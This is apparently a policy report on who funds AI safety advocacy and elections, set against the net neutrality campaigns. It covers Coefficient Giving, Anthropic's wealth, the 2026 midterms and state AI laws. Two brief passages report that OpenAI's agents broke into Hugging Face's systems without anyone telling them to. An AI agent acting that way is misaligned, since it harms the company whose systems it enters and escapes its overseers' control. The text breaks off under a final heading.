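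Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Some of this growth is real, but many of the new grants cover several years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years, and Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two.

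Coefficient says these sums pay for technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means bringing more people into the work. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Counting that grant as campaign money repeats the mistake of counting Harvard's grants. Leaving out all research would also be wrong, because campaigners use it. Redwood's chief scientist, for example, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and the findings are useful to anyone who wants stricter rules.

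The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, gives a still larger total, saying that the donors have spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's article on these figures deceptive. By the project's own count, only about $611 million went to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion in its history, much of it for causes such as global health and farm animals, so the $5.9 billion probably includes many of those grants.

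Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. He blamed "propaganda money" for the gap. But the two countries differ in many ways that could affect poll results, including what people can safely tell a pollster. If donors had turned Americans against AI, American opinion should have worsened as their spending grew, and a single comparison between countries can't show whether it did.

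### Donors with a stake in the result

The Ford Foundation owned shares in companies that stood to gain from net neutrality. By the end of 2013 it held about $6.8 million of Google stock and $11 million of Microsoft stock, together almost 3 percent of its corporate shares. A Ford spokesman told The Federalist that its investment strategy was completely separate from its grant-making.

Ford's holdings were probably too small to have motivated its grants. To recover a single year's $4 million in grants, Ford would have needed both stocks to rise by about 22 percent because of the rules. It also held shares in Comcast, which opposed the rules.

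The movement of people between Ford, its grantees and the FCC is a better reason for concern. Gigi Sohn oversaw Ford's grants on media policy, left in 2001 to found Public Knowledge, which Ford then funded, and joined Wheeler's staff at the FCC in 2013. Jenny Toomey ran another Ford grantee, the Future of Music Coalition, before taking over Sohn's old role at Ford in 2007. Nobody has shown that either acted improperly. Still, when the same few people make the grants, spend them and advise the regulator, people who see the problem differently may struggle to be heard.

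Companies also give to advocacy groups, and they have more to lose than foundations do. New America, the think tank that houses the Open Technology Institute, had received $14.1 million from Ford and Open Society by NewsBusters' count. It received more than $21 million from Google, its longtime leader Eric Schmidt and his family foundation, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Santa Clara University.

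Barry Lynn ran New America's Open Markets programme, a ten-person team that argued Google and other large companies had too much power. In June 2016 the team held a conference on monopolies where Senator Elizabeth Warren spoke. New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, was about to meet Google's top lobbyist and wanted to know why no one had warned Google. In one email she told Lynn to "just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others".

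A year later the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and Open Markets published a 150-word statement praising the decision. Schmidt complained to Slaughter, and within days she told Lynn that his team had to leave.

The Intercept (2017) obtained Lynn's side of the correspondence, in which he wrote that Google's reaction to the statement was the reason. Slaughter replied that Google's response had played no part, and that Lynn's behaviour had troubled her and his colleagues for more than a year. The emails don't establish who was right about 2017. But the 2016 email is damaging either way, because it shows the head of a think tank telling a researcher to think about a donor when planning his work.

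Google supported net neutrality, so its money posed little threat to New America's work on that issue. The money became a problem when another team at New America criticised Google, so a donor's record on one issue is a poor guide to how it will treat a grantee on another.

AI groups may soon face a similar problem. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be a main channel for the fortunes from the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) points out that Coefficient also funds Redwood, which investigated OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor. Nobody has shown that Redwood went easier on Anthropic. But groups that scrutinise AI companies could come to depend on people whose wealth is in one company's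 shares, which would give them a reason to criticise that company's rivals more readily.

Conservative critics have begun to shift their argument from the amount of money to its source. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, questions the independence of organisations that warn about AI with money from Anthropic's allies. The question is fair to ask of any such group, and the answer depends on what the group does when Anthropic is at fault.

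### Disclosure, other donors and the opponents' money

Foundations usually answer that their grants are public. Watchdog.org could compile its total because Ford publishes a database of its grants. Groups on the other side have often been harder to trace. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) notes that Innovation Council Action, which opposes AI regulation and is backed by Sacks, is a 501(c)(4) with different filing requirements from a super PAC, a committee that can spend without limit on elections. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found in a company filing that two of the group's three directors are senior executives at Sacks's investment firm, Craft Ventures. Craft says it is not a donor and its employees may sit on boards in a personal capacity.

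Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of their posts did not mention payment. Model Republic is a project of the Midas Project, an advocacy group with its own position in the debate.

Disclosure lets outsiders judge a group's claims with its donors in mind, but it does not protect the group's staff. New America's ties to Google were known, and Lynn's team still had to leave.

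Having many donors protects staff better, because a group can then survive losing one. Public Knowledge's cap on each corporate donor's share of its budget serves the same purpose. Lynn's team carried on as an independent organisation, the Open Markets Institute. The AI field looks weak here if one funder really supplies 71 percent of its money. Weiss-Blatt's map includes hundreds of organisations, and Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that this shows a field "more fragmented and less sinister" than the critics describe. But those groups can disagree with one another and still all depend on the same donor.

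Polls are the best answer to the charge that donors invented the demand. The Ford Foundation cited a finding that 80 percent of Americans opposed letting providers create fast lanes, and MapLight, which tracks money in politics, cited a 2017 poll in which more than 75 percent favoured net neutrality. Those are large majorities for a subject few people follow. But most people will say they oppose a slow lane, while few have a view on Title II, so the polls support the campaign's aim more than the legal route that Brunner and her allies insisted on.

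On AI, Adelstein argues that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, while the donors worry about human extinction. If donors had created the fear, the public would probably share more of their concerns. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in the November 2026 elections. This lends the argument some support, because data centres are far from the donors' main concern.

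Advocates also reply that industry spends more. For net neutrality this is true, though the usual figures have the same flaw as the $196 million. MapLight found that Comcast, AT&T, Verizon and the cable industry's trade association had spent $572 million on federal lobbying since 2008, but that total covers every issue they lobbied on. Sunlight Foundation's *How telecoms and cable have dominated net neutrality lobbying* (2014) offers a fairer comparison by counting only the lobbying reports that mentioned net neutrality between 2005 and 2013. It found 472 from the ten most active opponents and 176 from the ten most active supporters. Google and Microsoft were among the supporters, so even the supporters' reports were largely corporate.

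The reply that the pro-industry side spends more does not work for AI elections. By Gage's count, super PACs favouring AI safety or attacking the industry spent $44.4 million in the 2026 midterms, while the pro-industry side spent $27.9 million. Anthropic supplied much of the safety money. These figures leave out ordinary lobbying, where the balance may be different.

### Did exposing the funders change anything?

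There seems to be no evidence that exposing the funders changed a vote or moved public opinion in either fight. The FCC adopted its rules the day after NewsBusters published the $196 million figure, and support for net neutrality was still above 75 percent two years later. The commissioners who repealed the rules in 2017 already opposed them and gained control of the FCC through a presidential election.

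Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, thinks the attacks on AI safety donors have persuaded politicians. He collected more than 10,000 posts from X and found that attacks on AI safety groups rose sharply after an Anthropic employee resigned in September 2026 with a widely read warning. The White House joined in by sharing a post that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". But Sacks and others around Trump had opposed AI regulation long before, so this is evidence that officials repeated the charge, not that it changed their minds. Johnston also cites polling by Blue Rose Research, which found that AI's importance to the public had risen more in one week than over the previous year, so the attacks did not stop people from paying attention.

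Some of the industry's opponents have tried the same tactic against it. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC funded partly by teachers' unions and AI workers, says its goal is to make AI money "politically toxic". All five of its general-election targets lost in November 2026. Four were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the swing. The fifth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, whose defeat the swing can't explain.

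The candidates Anthropic's money helped are more informative, because they came from both parties. The Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's net neutrality law, while most of the Republicans lost. Voters seem to have chosen by party, regardless of who paid for the adverts. A pollster could test the effect of revealing the funder more directly by showing the same argument to two random groups and telling only one group who paid for it.

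## Who pays for AI risk advocacy, and for which harms

Donors give far more to prevent AI catastrophes than to deal with harms AI already causes. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. In October 2025 ten foundations announced Humanity AI, an alliance that plans to spend $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, on AI's effects on jobs, democracy, education, culture and security.

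Most funding for work on catastrophic AI risk seems to go to research and to training researchers. Policy groups also get some, but the largest donors do not report how much. Election money comes from companies, individuals and 501(c)(4) groups, not charities.

### Research grants

The best overview is *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of donors posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in summer 2026. It describes many of its figures as best guesses, and it counts some money twice because donors give to one another. The table adds Humanity AI, which the digest leaves out.

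| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Concerns it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Frontier AI; the possible interests of digital minds |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biological and cyber threats, model safety, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
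| Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million | Threats to humanity's long-term survival |
| Humanity AI | Announced in October | About $100 million a year | Jobs, democracy, education, culture, security |

Coefficient's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI safety and security. Besides making large grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI, it funded training early on. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer programme that Stanford students ran as a side project, whose first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work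 full-time in the field.

Some of Coefficient's AI money is for issues other than catastrophe. It set aside $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives far less but is more explicit about the laws he wants. His priorities include certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. His fund made 89 grants in 2025.

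The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tallinn helped to found, gives grants and runs its own campaigns. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. Its largest gift came in 2021, when Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin donated cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million. The institute works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI, and publishes an index that rates AI companies on safety.

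The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, began making these grants only in 2026. By the summer it had announced $130 million in grants and planned to give $1 billion across all its causes that year. The $250 million in the table is the digest's estimate of the AI safety part. The digest counts two staff on that work, compared with 70 at Coefficient. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's programme on AI risks.

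### Policy groups and campaigners

Coefficient does not report its policy spending separately, but individual grants show the scale. In 2025 it recommended $11.5 million in general support over two years for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. That is about $5.8 million a year for one organisation, while Ford gave all its net neutrality groups combined about $4 million a year.

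Most policy grants are smaller. Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited bids for work on law, policy and international coordination, typically at $200,000 to $2 million a year. It covered only catastrophic risks.

Some of the money also pays for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, plans to spend $10 million on coverage of AI by the end of 2027, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). Critics of the net neutrality campaign would recognise the worry that such funding could influence lawmakers, who treat press coverage as a sign of what matters. How serious the worry is depends on whether newsrooms that take the money also report stories that embarrass the safety movement.

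Funders concerned with present harms started at about the same time. By 2017 the Omidyar Network, the Knight and Hewlett foundations and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman had put $26 million into an initiative on AI ethics and governance at Harvard and MIT, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Humanity AI continues this focus on present harms, with some of the same donors as the internet campaigns. Its members include Omidyar, Packard, and three of the five foundations behind NetGain (Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla).

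Almost none of these donors divide their spending by harm, so most of the next table can only name who pays.

| Harm | Research grants | Policy groups and campaigns | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, mass-casualty misuse | Coefficient, Longview, Tallinn and others: most of about $1.8 billion expected in 2026 | Coefficient, Tallinn, FLI; no total | Public First; no split by harm |
| Discrimination and surveillance | Humanity AI members; no split | Ford and other Humanity AI members; no split | No dedicated spending identified |
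| Children | OpenAI Foundation; no split | No total | Some candidates' adverts; no split |
| Jobs | Humanity AI, Epoch's new economics work; no split | Humanity AI; no split | Some candidates' adverts; no split |
| Concentrated power | No total | Omidyar, Pro-Human AI Coalition; no total | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together: about $16 million raised or announced by mid-October |

The table overstates the gap between the first row and the others, though better accounting would not close it. Foundations in Humanity AI also support civil rights and privacy groups through their ordinary grants, and unions and trial lawyers pay for work on jobs and children that no list of AI donors would include. Much of the $1.8 billion pays for computing power and researchers' salaries. The two sides may be much closer in their spending on advocacy alone.

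### The 2026 election

Leading the Future, the main pro-industry network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the network had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October 2026. Brockman had cancelled a second $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, and Conway's spokesman said Conway regretted donating.

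On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network of super PACs supports candidates of both parties who want binding rules for AI companies. Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million by mid-October. Tomorrow Together, a newer Democratic group, announced $4 million in spending.

Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October. Gage's count after the election was lower, at $44.4 million, probably because it covered only super PAC spending, while Curi's included gifts from individuals, such as researchers at OpenAI and Redwood. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he gave because he feared the AI industry's money would frighten politicians into silence, as he thought crypto money had in 2024.

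Estimates of total spending also differ. On 6 November, Gage put spending by AI-focused super PACs on both sides at $72.3 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, based on a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Both totals predate the post-election filings due on 3 December. The cryptocurrency industry spent about $170 million in the same elections, more than double either figure.

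The largest fight was a June primary for a safe Democratic seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite Public First's larger spending, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

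In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it had chosen. Its biggest bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Tomorrow Together's six targets all lost too. Public First also spent heavily on some Republicans who lost, including an Alabama candidate whose primary campaign it had supported with $960,000, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

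These win records are little evidence of how much money affects elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that super PACs raise their win rates by giving small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. The main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Tomorrow Together's candidates all won, but they ran in a Democratic landslide.

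*US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that, outside some local contests, AI did not decide how people voted.

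Candidates mostly talked about harms that voters already feel. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic campaigns using messages about technology companies in 136 federal and governors' races, and cites estimates that $60 million was spent on adverts mentioning AI or the industry's accountability. The group had found only two adverts about Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Most of the new ones linked the companies and their data centres to high prices or political corruption. Others dealt with protecting children, insurers using AI to refuse care, or the dangers of AI itself. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns for stricter laws and wants Democrats to keep using this message, but its examples are adverts that campaigns paid to broadcast.

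### One donor's share

Coefficient supplied nearly three quarters of the 2025 giving in the funder digest and is expected to supply a little over half in 2026. No foundation was as dominant in the internet campaigns. Ford was the largest donor in many of them, but Open Society, MacArthur, Knight and others also gave large sums.

Coefficient Giving can make large grants quickly. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an AI safety institute. Helen Brunner's fund was about as quick, but its grants were much smaller. A smaller foundation would struggle to give one group enough to hire dozens of researchers and buy the computing power they need. Coefficient has also worked on AI risk since 2015, when few other donors took it seriously, and has staff who can judge technical proposals. It argues that money now is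 worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

Coefficient decides quickly because fewer people check each decision. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Bad decisions would matter less in a field with many donors, where another funder could support an idea that Coefficient had wrongly rejected.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, admits in his annual letter that he spent several years half-expecting AI progress to slow down, and that people who expected faster progress predicted better than he did. He also warns against the "strategic funder" who treats grantees almost like subcontractors. This candour counts in his favour, but grantees still can't easily find other funding if he makes a mistake. Many AI groups could close, as Media Access Project did, if Coefficient changed its priorities.

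Grantees may also hesitate to criticise a donor they depend on. Public Knowledge caps the share of its budget that comes from any one company, but few AI safety groups could cap Coefficient's share of theirs without shrinking drastically.

Coefficient's falling share suggests that this problem is easing. Coefficient has also raised more from donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, directing over $200 million of their money in 2025. But several of the fastest-growing donors have money in the same few companies.

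### Fortunes tied to AI companies

Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures also invested. All four now pay for AI safety work, directly or through their foundations. Omidyar, which funds work on present harms, took a stake in Anthropic in 2024, saying it aimed to hold the company to its ethical commitments. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its share of OpenAI. FLI's biggest gift came from cryptocurrency, so an AI crash would affect FLI less.

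Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 greatly increased the money that could go to charity. The listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, or $112 billion. The company will also match employees' gifts, in some cases three to one, though most employees cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

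How much of this will go to AI risk is unknown. Many of the company's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours global health as well as AI safety, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). The founders' pledge is also voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, *Voluntary, revocable*, 2026).

There is a good case for taking this money. People who build AI systems understand them, and many worry about the same risks as the campaigners. If AI advances quickly, the companies' shares should rise, leaving more to spend on the resulting dangers when it is most needed. An endowment invested in property or government bonds would not grow in the same way.

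The same link makes the funding unreliable. If Anthropic's share price halved, the founders' $112 billion would become $56 billion, and groups that had hired staff because of the pledge would have to lay them off. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, promised well over $100 million to causes that included AI safety. FTX collapsed that November, many grantees never received their money, and some later had to return what they had spent. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) describes the movement as still recovering.

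Donors may also become reluctant to support laws that would hurt the companies. Anthropic's founders have far more to lose than Ford did with its small holdings in Google and Microsoft. If a strict law cut Anthropic's value by a tenth from the listing price, the founders would lose $2.8 billion on the shares they mean to keep and $11.2 billion on the shares they mean to give away. A founder who cared nothing for personal wealth could still sincerely oppose the law because it would leave less money for safety research or malaria nets.

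The evidence so far is mixed on whether funders' financial interests shape the advocacy they pay for. Anthropic paid for a campaign for binding rules on companies like itself, which would be odd if it cared only about its share price, though a company that already meets a standard may gain when its rivals have to meet it too. Tallinn funds work on speed limits and off-switches, which could cost him a great deal as an Anthropic investor. A harder test would be whether Anthropic supported a law that forced it to stop building more capable models.

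### Catastrophe or present harms

Donors focused on catastrophe argue that it deserves priority because nobody could undo it. A biased hiring tool does serious damage, but a court can order the company to stop using it and pay compensation. No such remedy would exist after an engineered pandemic, or after people had lost control of a system more capable than they are. These donors also think time is short, and Coefficient's leaders believe that AI could transform the world within the next few years. Finally, they say that an extra dollar does more good on a neglected problem, and that established organisations, laws and lawyers already address discrimination and surveillance.

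Donors and scholars who focus on present harms reply that people are already losing jobs, loans and liberty because of automated decisions. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI researchers answered that the letter's talk of powerful digital minds exaggerated what the systems could do and distracted from the companies responsible for the harm. On this view, enforcing rules on today's systems is the best protection against future ones. Mike Kubzansky, who ran the Omidyar Network, called for "seat belts and catalytic converters", meaning safeguards such as audits and tools for detecting faked videos.

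Part of this dispute is about facts, and events have weakened the claim that loss of control is only speculation. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to. But the incident also supports the other side's remedy, because a company had deployed a dangerous product without adequate safeguards, and existing liability law may cover that.

Critics also say that warnings of extinction make people care less about everyday harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophe made readers worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about the public, but it doesn't show what happens when a legislator has time for only one AI bill, or when a small advocacy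 group must choose between hiring a biosecurity expert and a civil rights lawyer.

The donors are mostly different people, so a Coefficient grant to prevent engineered pandemics rarely takes money away from a civil rights group. But a field with ten times the money can hire more of the available experts, write more of the draft bills and send more people to meetings with officials. Ford's roundtable for civil rights groups was a response to a similar imbalance.

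A few alliances now include both camps. FLI and Omidyar sit on the steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition with the Canadian AI institute Mila, the businessman Frank McCourt's Project Liberty and the group Ergo Impact. More than 50 organisations have joined the coalition, which says it wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". It plans to coordinate state, federal and international policy work, test campaign messages and encourage a market for better products. Through Guardrails Alliance, AI workers and teachers' unions pay for the same attacks on industry-backed candidates.

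These aims are broad enough that no member has to give anything up. In 2018, internet policy groups and civil rights groups failed to combine their demands on the platforms, even though those demands were compatible. The coalition will face a harder choice when Congress offers protections that one camp wants in exchange for overriding state laws that the other relies on.

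## Which strategies carry over to AI law

Winning state laws first has carried over to AI better than the internet campaigns' other strategies. California and New York now regulate the developers of the most advanced models, and Congress has so far refused to override those laws. Early funding has also helped, though the groups that received it won much less than they first asked for. Broad coalitions, threats of ballot measures and appeals to federal agencies have had mixed results, because AI campaigns lack some of the conditions that made these strategies work before.

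### Funding groups before an opening

Helen Brunner's case for patient funding assumes that groups already know how to draft a law when a politician becomes willing to act. Groups in California did when Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the state's net neutrality law, took up AI. He attended "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, according to a New York Times report quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten. In 2024 he introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by AI. The blog, which took the supporters' side, credits much of the bill's detail to three sponsoring groups.

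One of the bill's three sponsors was the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a charity that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded, according to Fortune (2024). Another was Encode Justice, a youth group. The third, Economic Security California Action, came from the movement against corporate power, and its sister organisation ran the foundation-backed Anti-Monopoly Fund. Economic Security California Action (2024) praised the bill for making room for "public benefit" in AI. The bill would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers who can't afford their own.

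Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message (California governor's office, 2024), he objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He then appointed a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and Wiener turned some of their recommendations into SB 53. Newsom signed it that September. The table draws on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analyses of the two bills, *SB 1047* (2024) and *SB 53* (2025).

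| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Secure AI Project, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action |
| Main duty | Prevent critical harms; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
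| Outside audits | Required | Dropped |
| Oversight | A new state board | Reports to the state's emergency services office |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 percent for repeat offences | $1 million |

SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, so the developer of even the smallest covered model could have faced a $10 million penalty. SB 53's full duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so its maximum fine is at most 0.2 percent of their yearly revenue. Many of the cuts to SB 53 came in amendments about a week before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, blames industry lobbying for them.

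Early funding probably still made a difference. Two of the three sponsors returned the next year with a narrower bill, SB 53, and Newsom's expert group would not have existed without the bill he vetoed. No election or court ruling explains the change, and the public had not yet seen AI agents attack anyone. But Anthropic also supported SB 53, and it already published a safety policy of the kind the law requires. The sponsors may have won only what at least one leading company was ready to accept.

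### Coordinating insiders and grassroots groups

The net neutrality coalition held together because it had one demand and someone paid to connect its members. AI campaigners have come closest to this when trying to block a proposal. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Attorneys general and governors from both parties had objected, as had children's safety groups and musicians' representatives. They did not have to agree on what an AI law should contain. Opponents of the copyright bills that an online protest stopped in 2012 did not have to agree on an alternative either.

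The Senate's vote to remove the ban overstates how much senators disliked it. Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted for removal after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn collapsed. It is also hard to give foundations much credit, because governors and attorneys general defend state power whether or not anyone funds a campaign.

Coalitions have found it harder to agree on what to ask for. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that campaigners should organise around what people already experience, such as data centres, prices and wages. It thinks the best-known warnings, about technical bias and human extinction, are often "disconnected from people's material realities". The local votes against data centres in November 2026 suggest that this approach helps recruit people. It may do less for donors who worry about engineered pandemics, because a town can block a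 data centre without making any AI model safer.

The European Commission gave campaigners a shared target when it published a draft AI Act in April 2021. Civil society groups pushed for bans on predictive policing and limits on biometric surveillance. Catherine Miller wrote in Alliance magazine during the negotiations that the technology industry was spending €97 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, more than the energy or finance industries.

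The groups won part of what they wanted in the final Act of 2024. It bans police from using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, and it bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical and safety uses. Some public bodies must also assess how high-risk systems would affect people's rights before using them. But police may still use live facial recognition for listed purposes, such as finding missing people, and the Act does not cover national security. Groups worried about catastrophic risks from AI also got some of what they wanted. The Future of Life Institute had campaigned to include general-purpose models, and the Act places extra duties on the most powerful ones despite resistance from France, Germany and Italy.

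Some of these gains have already been delayed. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring and credit, matter most to groups fighting discrimination. A 2026 amendment postponed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology's *December U.S. Newsletter* (2025) had warned that parts of the proposal would significantly dilute protections for fundamental rights. A European statute is harder to repeal than an FCC rule, but a legislature can delay the parts that have not yet taken effect.

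### Winning state law first

California's net neutrality law depended on a ready-made text and a federal government that could not easily override it. AI campaigners now have a ready-made text in California's SB 53. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, co-written by Alex Bores, in June 2025. As passed, it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of it with language close to SB 53's. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours against California's usual 15 days, and a new office to oversee developers. California's law helped New York pass its own, but it also gave opponents a weaker model to point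 to.

Whether the federal government can override these laws is still in dispute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes attempts to do so since December 2025, when President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the BEAD broadband money. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, but grant conditions can weaken one, as California has found with its net neutrality law.

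In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no such authority. The 2019 net neutrality ruling gives states some support because it held that an agency can't override state law in an area it has no power to regulate. But the FTC has a stronger case than the FCC had, because the FTC polices deceptive business practices and would argue that some state laws push companies to make their AI less accurate. No court has decided the question.

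Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 law, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems. Before a court could rule, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies mainly on notice. EPIC said it removed important safety and testing requirements. Polis had signed the original law with reservations and the state had already delayed it, so the lawsuits were not the only cause. The change resembles the retreat Ozer describes in privacy law, from limits on what companies do to a duty to tell people about it.

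Congress could settle the matter by preempting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group called the draft too weak. The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would block new state requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate the companies and people that use AI.

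In November Trahan proposed changing the bill so that it sets a floor that states could exceed. If, for example, the federal rule gave companies 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour rule, and a state that allowed 30 days would have to tighten its rule. A ceiling would override New York's rule. A floor might also avoid the dispute that stopped the 2022 privacy bill, when Californians feared losing a stronger law. Courts would still have to decide hard cases, such as a state that requires more audits but fewer reports.

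The midterms improved the states' position. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but sees some chance of a federal standard. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Threatening a ballot measure

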